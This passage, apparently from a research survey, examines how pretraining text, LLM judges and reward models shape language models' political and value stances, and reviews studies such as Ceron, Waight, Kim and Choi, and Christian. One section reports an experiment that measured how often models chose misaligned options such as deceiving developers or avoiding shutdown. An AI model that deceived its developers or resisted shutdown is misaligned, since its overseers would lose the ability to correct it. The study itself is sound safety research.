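| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 demonstrations | Olmo 3 after SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
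| Olmo 3 preference data | Olmo 3 after DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all the data, and by a much wider margin in the post-training data. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when tested on US news articles that people had labelled. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The researchers also checked the direction of the lean without using the classifier's labels for it, by counting articles from well-known news outlets. Left-leaning outlets published 80% to 86% of these articles, but this is weak evidence because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list count as left-leaning.

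The correlations average 0.88, including 0.93 between the finished Olmo 3 chat model and the preference data. Supervised fine-tuning raises Olmo 3's correlation only from about 0.91 to 0.96. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, which the paper attributes to the model's many invalid answers.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Each correlation uses only eight data points, one per policy, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. The rise in Olmo 3's correlation after supervised fine-tuning is well within this uncertainty.

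The choice of policies is a bigger problem. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position for four of the eight and the right-wing position for the rest. The stances below follow from Ceron and colleagues' document counts.

| Policy | Left-wing position | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | Support | 0.51 | 0.52 |
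| Expanded welfare state | Support | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Oppose | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | Oppose | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | Oppose | −0.47 | −0.41 |

A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side on all eight policies with equal firmness would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb, both higher than the correlations for the real models trained on those datasets. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that the models and the text share a general lean, but much weaker evidence that the balance of documents on each topic, such as immigration, sets a model's stance on that topic.

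The RefinedWeb and Pile columns are also nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. The average across all pairs of pretraining corpora is 0.96. Since Falcon 2 has a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, although it wasn't trained on the Pile. A high correlation therefore hardly distinguishes a model's own corpus from another. Ceron and colleagues chose separate corpora, which ruled out a single shared dataset as the source of the lean. But corpora with no dataset in common can still draw on the same web, so a sharper test would need corpora whose stances differ more.

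Post-training could also explain a finished model's stances. Olmo 3's post-training demonstrations lean the same way as its pretraining text, and significantly more strongly on five of the eight policies. The base model's correlation of 0.92 helps separate the two explanations because that model hadn't yet undergone supervised fine-tuning, though its second pretraining stage did include some instruction data.

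The classifiers may also be biased. On 200 documents that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 mini was right 69% to 86% of the time when it reported a position, depending on the policy. If its errors tend to go in one direction, they will make all the corpora look more alike than they are.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that their correlations are "associative rather than causal" and don't show that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

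### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used more data points and compared models' stances with those of survey respondents as well as those in pretraining corpora. It covered 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion and voting rights. In an existing survey, at least 1,500 Americans per case had said whether they agreed with the court. The researchers put the same questions to eight chat models, 30 times each. They also searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the decision, from 1 to 5.

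The stances of two versions of an early OLMo chat model correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. These two models and GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. This is some evidence against a general left-wing lean as the explanation, since a model that was simply left-wing should match Democrats at least as well as it matches a corpus. For Llama 3 70B, however, the correlations with RedPajama (0.53) and Democrats (0.48) were too close to tell apart.

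The correlations weren't specific to a model's own corpus either. Six of the eight models had significant correlations with all three of those corpora, regardless of which they had trained on. The other two, T0 and BLOOMZ, had no significant correlation even with the corpora closest to their own training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the three corpora have similar leanings. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, might also be responsible, because it was one of the models tested. If its own opinion of a decision affected its ratings, every corpus would appear somewhat closer to a language model's views. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a person's on 60 documents, so such a bias is possible.

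Unlike Ceron and colleagues, they found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. But only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in the demonstrations, and only 10 in the preference data, so they could easily have missed a real link.

### Training further on chosen text

Researchers can get better evidence of cause and effect by changing the text a model is trained on. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with two small models from 2019, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each of six collections of similar size, which were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and the same three from Reddit. Then they gave the models the Political Compass Test.

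Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Since both started from the same checkpoint, the text must explain at least part of the difference. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved it from 2.97 on the authoritarian side of the social axis to 3.03 on the libertarian side. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news collections by 0.64, on a 20-point scale. More text and more passes through it didn't produce an extremist model. Feng and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that a lean from the original pretraining is hard to change. They didn't train the models as assistants afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether users would have seen the shifts.

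Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) added that step in *State media control influences large language models*. They first measured how much Chinese state messaging a public corpus contains by searching for long runs of words shared with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. This method did not require a language model to judge anyone's stance. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

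Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread to other sites. Counting documents by outlet would miss these copies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) links web data to state-controlled outlets and finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. The share that began as state messaging could be higher.

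Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general web text. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 model that had only the fine-tuning. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time.

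The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and comparing scripted with unscripted news best isolates the effect of the scripts. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China "is a democratic country", while the one trained on web text called it autocratic.

This is good evidence that a lean from pretraining text can survive instruction tuning, but it probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a normal training run. Waight and colleagues point out that their models were trained on the articles last, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. There was also almost no other Chinese text to offset the articles. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete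 reversal.

### Pretraining from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. They tested the models on scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

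| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Because everything after pretraining was the same, the 25-point gap can be attributed to the pretraining text.

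After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, the opposite of what you would predict by counting the documents on each side. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Whatever the reason, a corpus can push a base model one way and the finished model the other, which is a serious problem for inferring a chat model's stances from its pretraining text.

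When the documents appeared in training mattered, as well as how many there were. When the researchers added the good examples only in an extra final stage, about 1% of the base model's training, the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran through the whole of pretraining. The late version used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Counting documents across the whole corpus doesn't account for this difference in timing.

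It is unclear how far this carries over to political stances. The synthetic documents were unusually concentrated, with about 2,800 written for each question in the main test set. But the effect also appeared on a second set with no matching documents, where the good examples cut the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by users, so they gave the models little direct training on these scenarios, whereas Olmo 3's demonstrations do contain political positions. Each condition also had only one training run, which took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours.

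A political version could build on an existing method. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to take a model with public checkpoints and data, go back to a saved checkpoint, edit the batches of text that came next, and rerun that part of pretraining. With Olmo 3, this could mean replacing documents that favour immigration with ones that oppose it, then giving the edited and original models the same post-training.

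The edit would have to be large enough to have a measurable effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that changing 0.001% of the training tokens generally had no measurable effect, while changing 0.1% had clear effects. Documents taking a side on restrictive migration policy made up about 0.6% of Ceron and colleagues' sample of the Pile. If their share of the tokens is similar, reversing the positions in just half of them would affect about 0.3% of the tokens, well above 0.1%.

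## Swapping the judge while everything else stays fixed

Changing the judge takes far fewer resources than changing the pretraining text, so researchers can train copies of one model under different judges and compare the copies' value profiles.

### The experiment step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether judge A makes a model more supportive of immigration than judge B does.

1. Save one checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and start every run from it.
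2. Fix the training prompts, the written rules for the judge, the algorithm and its settings.
3. Choose several random seeds and use the same ones for both judges.
4. Decide whether the starting model writes all the candidate answers in advance or each copy writes its own during training.
5. Train some copies on judge A's scores and others on judge B's.
6. Ask every finished model the same questions, in several wordings, and have a model unrelated to either judge classify the stances.

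The two judges may interpret the same rules differently, and that difference is part of what the experiment measures. But if the developer adapts the rules to each judge, the comparison no longer isolates the judge's effect.

Swapping the judge also changes all of its traits at once. Compared with judge B, judge A may score longer answers higher, use the scoring scale differently and give more credit to answers that favour immigration. A difference between the trained models shows that the choice of judge mattered, but not that the judges' political leanings caused the difference.

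### Fixed answers and new answers

With fixed candidates, the starting model writes every answer before training begins, and both judges score the same answers. Suppose the researchers collect 10,000 pairs of answers for DPO, and the judges disagree about which answer is better in 1,200 of them. The two training sets differ only in those 1,200 reversed labels, so the labels must explain any difference between the trained models beyond chance. The researchers can also read the 1,200 pairs to check whether they have anything to do with immigration.

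*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* comes close to this design. For each of 49 values, it selected 4,000 existing pairs in which one answer clearly fit the value better, then trained four base models on them with DPO. Training on a value's pairs consistently made the models follow that value more. But no two values shared any pairs, so the training sets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. A strict swap would apply all 49 sets of labels to the same pairs.

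The drawback of fixed candidates is that neither judge can directly teach a stance that no candidate expresses.

PPO and GRPO train the model on answers it writes during training, so the judge also affects the later training data. Suppose the starting model takes a side in three out of eight answers about immigration. Judge A scores two-sided answers slightly higher, and judge B scores answers that take a side slightly higher. After a few hundred steps, the model takes a side in one answer out of eight under judge A and in six out of eight under judge B. From then on, judge A rarely scores a partisan answer, so any preference it has between the sides has little effect. Judge B scores many partisan answers and can push the model towards one side, so a small disagreement about format has given it much more influence over the model's opinions.

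A developer who uses GRPO will get this combined effect and should measure it as a whole. To find out how much of it comes from the labels, researchers can save the answers from judge A's run, have judge B score them, and train two more copies of the model on those answers, one with each judge's scores.

### Controls

Training is partly random, so a second run with the same judge and a different seed shows how much a model's value profile can vary when the judge stays the same. A difference between models trained with different judges is weak evidence that the judge matters unless it is clearly larger than that variation.

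Another control shuffles judge A's scores among the answers to the same prompt. The model still sees the same prompts and the same spread of scores, but the scores no longer depend on the answers. If the model's stance still shifts, the match between scores and answers can't be the cause. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same logic in an experiment on political even-handedness. It adds to each training prompt a label describing the editorial perspective of the example answer, then compares the resulting model with one trained with shuffled labels and one trained without labels.

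The results of a small swap might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Answers that support immigration |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% |
| Judge A, seed 1 | 55% |
| Judge A, seed 2 | 51% |
| Judge B, seed 1 | 44% |
| Judge B, seed 2 | 46% |
| Judge A, shuffled scores | 43% |

The average under judge A is 53%, eight points higher than under judge B. Runs with the same judge differ by two to four points, so the gap is probably real, but two seeds per judge are too few to establish it confidently. The shuffled run suggests that about three points of the rise from 40% are unrelated to either judge's preferences.

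Shuffling has a drawback, which Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, explain. It destroys everything the scores teach, including things both judges agree on, such as keeping to the requested format. The shuffled model then barely moves from its starting point, which makes it a poor comparison for models that have moved a long way. Kim and Choi instead remove only what the judges disagree about. Both judges score every answer, and the model trains on

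r = c + αs

where c is the average of the two scores, and s is half the difference between the score from the run's own judge and the score from the other judge. If judge A gives an answer 8 and judge B gives it 6, c is 7, and s is 1 in judge A's run and −1 in judge B's. Setting α to 1 gives each run its own judge's score. Setting it to 0 gives both runs the average, so any remaining difference between them must be chance.

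Judges can also differ in how much they change a model, regardless of the direction of the change. A judge that gives nearly every answer 7 out of 10 produces many groups of answers with tied scores, which give GRPO no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges in reinforcement learning, therefore measures both how well each judge separates the eight answers in a group and how good the trained models are.

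Researchers can allow for this by comparing checkpoints at the same distance from the starting model, for example the same KL divergence, as well as after the same number of steps. Suppose judge B's runs in the table moved only half as far as judge A's, and their support for immigration reached 51% when they were trained to the same distance. Six of the eight points would then come from judge A moving the model farther in the same number of steps, and only two from judge A moving it in a different direction. Both comparisons are worth reporting, because a developer who trains for the usual number of steps will get all eight points, and matching on distance alone can hide that effect.

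### Judges that prefer answers expressing a view

A judge can affect a value profile openly, by scoring answers higher when they express a particular view. People can detect this by reading the answers and their scores.

No published study appears to train otherwise identical models under different off-the-shelf judges and compare their political or moral values. Studies with a suitable design have measured other things. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trains two small Qwen models with GRPO under either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but it measures the quality of their answers. It scores them with GPT-OSS-120B, which is a reasonable choice for quality but would be too closely related to GPT-OSS-20B for a study of values.

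*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains several judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, uses them to train other models, and has GPT-OSS-120B score the results. This design works well for finding the best substitute for GPT-OSS-120B as a judge, but not for measuring political lean.

Off-the-shelf judges are likely to differ. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave three open reward models pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, but by different amounts. The best evidence on whether such differences survive training comes from experiments that keep the same judge and change what it rewards.

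*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a political judge swap. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Some criteria measured how far an answer argued for liberal or conservative positions. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and left the other weights alone. For each training prompt, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same.

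The researchers did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The more the reward favoured conservative argument, the more conservative all three models became, even on political topics left out of training. Their range of leanings was comparable to that of existing models, and in some cases wider. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the answers were, so the models had not simply become worse at everything.

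A separate OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, measured the lean by estimating whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer better. It is related to GPT-OSS 20B but not to the other two models, which also shifted. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a judge's preference for one side's arguments can determine a model's lean. It can't show how much the effects of two ordinary judges would differ, because Gaebler and colleagues set the size of the preference by hand. An ordinary judge's preference might be much weaker, and other preferences might outweigh it.

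Changing the judge's written rules can have a much smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, so the model wrote new answers throughout training. Each pair of runs compared rules that emphasised a value, such as empathy or social harmony, with rules that played it down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rules that emphasised the value. On a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, the average answer moved by 0.17 of a level.

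The effect is modest given that Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, out of 3,602, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. When they sampled values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers therefore can't assume that every kind-sounding instruction to a judge makes a model more agreeable, and they would have to test each one.

The nearest thing to a published comparison of training judges on a political measure is in Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Their method trains a model to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. For half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts, which are open requests such as "Tell me about" followed by a topic, the judge sees two example answers with a subtle slant, one to the left and one to the right. It then places the model's answer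 between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and rates its substance from 0 to 2. The reward is the product of two numbers:

| Slant score | Reward for slant | | Substance score | Reward for substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (balanced) | 4 | | 2 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 5 | 1 | | 0 | 0 |

A balanced, substantive answer scores 12, but the same answer scores 6 if another judge considers it slightly left-wing. Training therefore targets the judge's idea of balance, so the choice of judge could matter a great deal. The judge's preference is also explicit, because the judge scores the slant of answers about politics.

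Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. To measure the result, they asked the model to praise and criticise 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and had GPT-5.5 compare its treatment of the two sides. The model's score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney 9.5.

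Phan and colleagues compare training judges in a single sentence, where they say that a stronger judge reduced the bias more and that other judges' scores confirmed this. They don't name the weaker judges or give any figures. The result suggests that the choice of judge affects how evenly a model treats the two sides, but the judges were compared by ability, not by opinion. The stronger judge may have reduced the bias more just because it was better at noticing subtle slant. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the example answers, and they don't say whether these stayed the same when the judge changed. If the answers changed too, that could matter, because the quality of examples varies widely between models. In the paper's audit, 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were different enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's.

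They provide much more detail on changing the scorer after training. All four scorers they tried found a large improvement in consistent framing, but the estimates ranged from 25 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 41 with GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had supplied the training signal, gave 39, so it didn't overstate the improvement. Because scorers can differ this much, researchers who swapped training judges and got models ten points apart would need to check that the gap appears with several scorers.

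### Influence through answers that never mention the value

Much of a model's training has nothing to do with politics, but a judge might still shift a political value there if its scores happen to push the model in that direction. Reading the answers wouldn't reveal this. A model can also pick up preferences from unrelated text written by another model, but here the model sees nothing the judge writes.

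Kim and Choi tested this possibility with animal preferences instead of political values, because animal preferences are easy to measure. They trained two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a strong preference for one animal scored them. The rules barred the lists from including the animals' names. Training used GRPO with groups of eight answers and ran for 80 steps.

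The measurement design is useful well beyond this example. Each run has a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that prefers a different animal. Take sloths and lemurs. Before and after training, Kim and Choi measure the student's preference margin B, which is the log-probability of "sloth" minus the log-probability of "lemur", averaged over 40 sentences that ask for a favourite. The effect of the judge is

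S = ½ [ (change in B under the sloth judge) − (change in B under the lemur judge) ]

A positive S means that the students moved towards their own judges' animals relative to each other.

One of their conditions shows why the partner is necessary. Over eight pairs of runs, the margin fell by an average of 0.59 under the sloth judge and 0.77 under the lemur judge. Something in the training moved both students towards lemurs, and the sloth judge reduced that movement in its student. With only the first figure, a reader would conclude that the sloth judge had turned its student against sloths. S is half the difference between the two figures, or 0.09. Across the conditions, the movement common to both students was between 1.4 and 8.5 times as variable as the effect of the judges, so a simple comparison before and after training would mostly have measured that movement.

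Kim and Choi crossed two students, two versions of the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for a total of 48 conditions. They excluded two conditions because the student broke the rules for the lists too often. The other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs each. Because they tested so many conditions, they limited the expected share of false positives among their findings to 5%.

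| Judge | Conditions with established transfer |
|---|---|
| Same base model as the student | 17 of 46 |
| Similar-sized model from the other family | 0 of 46 |
| 8-billion-parameter model from either family | 0 of 16 |

In all 17, the student moved towards the judge's animal. With a 5% error rate, about one of them may be a false positive, but chance can't explain the overall pattern. On an uncorrected test, 24 conditions favoured the judge's animal, when chance alone would produce about two. When Kim and Choi applied the α = 0 control in two conditions, the transfer disappeared, although the students had moved as far from their starting points as before. This is good evidence that the disagreement between the judges caused the transfer.

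The effects were very small. S ranged from 0.011 to 0.082 across the 17 conditions. At the top of that range, the ratio between the probabilities of the two names differed by 18% between partner runs. A difference of that size would separate a model that supports immigration in 50% of its answers from one that does so in 54%. Sampled answers changed even less. In the 12 conditions where Kim and Choi sampled answers, no change in the students' choice of animal remained significant after correction, and the changes that were significant before correction were all below one percentage point.

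Transfer may still have occurred in the conditions marked "not established". Some of them had only eight pairs of runs, which might miss an effect this small. The contrast between kinds of judge is more convincing, because same-model judges had a clearly larger effect than other-family judges when Kim and Choi pooled all 46 conditions. Belonging to the student's family also wasn't enough, since the larger judges included models from that family.

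Kim and Choi then tried 12 conditions closer to a value profile, with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six showed an established shift in how the student described its own manner, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two. Changes in the choices implied by the student's probabilities never exceeded one percentage point. So even when a judge has this kind of influence, its preference doesn't reliably predict the direction of the shift.

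In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used fixed candidates instead. They found that a judge's labels on number lists raised a student's preference for the judge's favourite animal relative to a control, and that reversing the labels lowered that preference.

### Ordinary judges

These experiments don't show that ordinary judges pass on political opinions through unrelated answers. Kim and Choi gave their judges unusually strong preferences and built them from the student's own base model. They also used the probability the judge assigned to the text as the reward, which is a much finer signal than a grade from 1 to 10. A coarse grade may well lose differences this small. Commercial training runs are also longer than 80 steps and use much larger models, and nobody has shown whether the effect would grow or fade under those conditions.

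Given these results, a developer can't dismiss the judge just because the training answers contain no politics, particularly if the judge and the policy share a base model. But effects this small are a poor explanation for a lean that users can see. Labels that openly favour one side have a much larger effect. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, they moved a model's stance on immigration by about half the scale.

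A developer can check for an open preference before training by having both judges score the same few hundred answers about immigration, chosen so that supportive and opposed answers are similar in length and quality. If neither judge's scores depend on an answer's stance, swapping one judge for the other probably won't change the model's stance much through open preferences. If only one judge favours supportive answers, the full experiment is worth running.

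Olmo 3's judge was Qwen3 32B, a model from another family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in that kind of pairing. If the judge affected Olmo 3's stance on immigration, it more likely did so through its scores on the political conversations among the general chat prompts than through its scores on everything else.

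## How a judge inherits values from its own pretraining

A judge swap can show that judge A makes a model more supportive of immigration than judge B does, but not where judge A's preference came from. Developers rarely train a judge from scratch. A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. A general-purpose model that grades answers has already gone through its own pretraining and post-training. The trained model's support for immigration can therefore come from the judge and, through it, from the judge's pretraining.

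The usual way of training a reward model leaves plenty of room for this. Training adjusts the scores r so that the formula

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

predicts the raters' choices. The comparisons only say which answers should score higher within the pairs that raters saw. If few of those pairs concern immigration, many different ways of scoring immigration answers would fit the data about equally well, and the one that training finds may depend on the model it started from.

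### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they didn't have to choose test answers in advance. There were about 256,000 replies for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. They call this method exhaustive token search. It involves no sampling, and a reward model can't refuse to answer.

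One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting from different base models. The two reward models gave their highest scores to different words. The table merges spellings that differ only in capitals or spaces.

| Place | Built on Gemma 2 2B | Built on Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | love | freedom |
| 2 | felicity | love |
| 3 | sonder | life |
| 4 | wonder | connection |
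| 5 | hope | imagination |

("Sonder", coined in 2012, is the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

Two models are too few to establish a general pattern. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model alone explained 27% of the variation in how similarly pairs of models ranked the tokens. But models with similar positions on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, also ranked the tokens similarly, and after controlling for that, the base model explained very little additional variation. The 2025 results justified a closer look at base models, but little more.

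### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* is a more thorough study by largely the same group. It tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3, using 54 wordings of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To infer values from the word rankings, the study used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

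When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. This is evidence against a general bias toward words such as "freedom", which would raise their rank in both cases.

The differences in emphasis were moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. With bell-shaped distributions, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both groups of models had, on average, more communion words (like "love") than agency words (like "freedom") among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

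Christian and colleagues also compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary of moral concepts. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity could therefore reflect a tendency to favor certain words more than a moral outlook.

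### Tracing the difference back

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should have it too. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as a reply. The chat versions differed in the same way as the reward models, and so did the base models, which had only been through pretraining. Base models are hard to question, but this test only compares the probabilities they give to words, so it doesn't need a usable answer.

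They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. Start from the formula for the ideal case of reward training, with π₁ as the starting model and π₂ as the tuned one:

π₂(y) = π₁(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) [ log π₂(y) − log π₁(y) ] + (1/β) log Z

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answers score higher. The published formula multiplies by β where it should divide, but that changes only the scale. The derivation works for any two models that assign nonzero probability to the same answers, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, called an implicit reward.

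In practice, the raw log-ratio picks out junk. Suppose Gemma gives some fragment of computer code a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹. The log-ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever write it. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 50%, the log-ratio is only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

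score = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

In this invented example, "Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the code fragment close to zero. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this copy with the original, using the same chat format as in training, all ten words ranked highest.

In a comparison of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest out of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. This result is striking because the method was not set up to look for agency or communion. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap was generally wider for larger models, though this may partly reflect confidence, because a model that puts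 more probability on its most likely word will produce a larger weighted score.

### Training reward models from different bases

The existing reward models differed in data, size and training method as well as in base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

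In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few, as the same comparisons moved the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while the Llama-based model's score for "families" rose and its score for "accuracy" fell. About a third of the way through training, the gap stopped narrowing, and it remained until the end.

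| Reward models compared | Comparisons | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | Over 630,000 | Wide |

Training on 100,000 comparisons is not always enough to remove inherited preferences. The model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and on the Skywork data its preference grew slightly, if anything. The pair in the last row kept a wide gap despite having about six times as much data. Its developers used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text. This method may also preserve the starting model's preferences, but nobody has tested that explanation separately.

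The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may also have favoured inheritance, since full fine-tuning might have erased more of the starting model's preferences, or erased them sooner.

Other biases seem to follow the base model too. *SteerRM* (2026) studied reward models' preference for answers formatted with headings and lists. Internal features linked to this preference in one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B could also be used to reduce it in five others with the same base architecture. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calculated which comparisons to weight more heavily to reduce bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, then reused the same weighting with other base models. Accuracy on the hard test cases rose by up to 16.0 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, but by no more than 2.8 for Llama 3.1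 8B. Neither result concerns values, but the second shows that the same change to the data can affect different base models quite differently.

### How far the finding reaches

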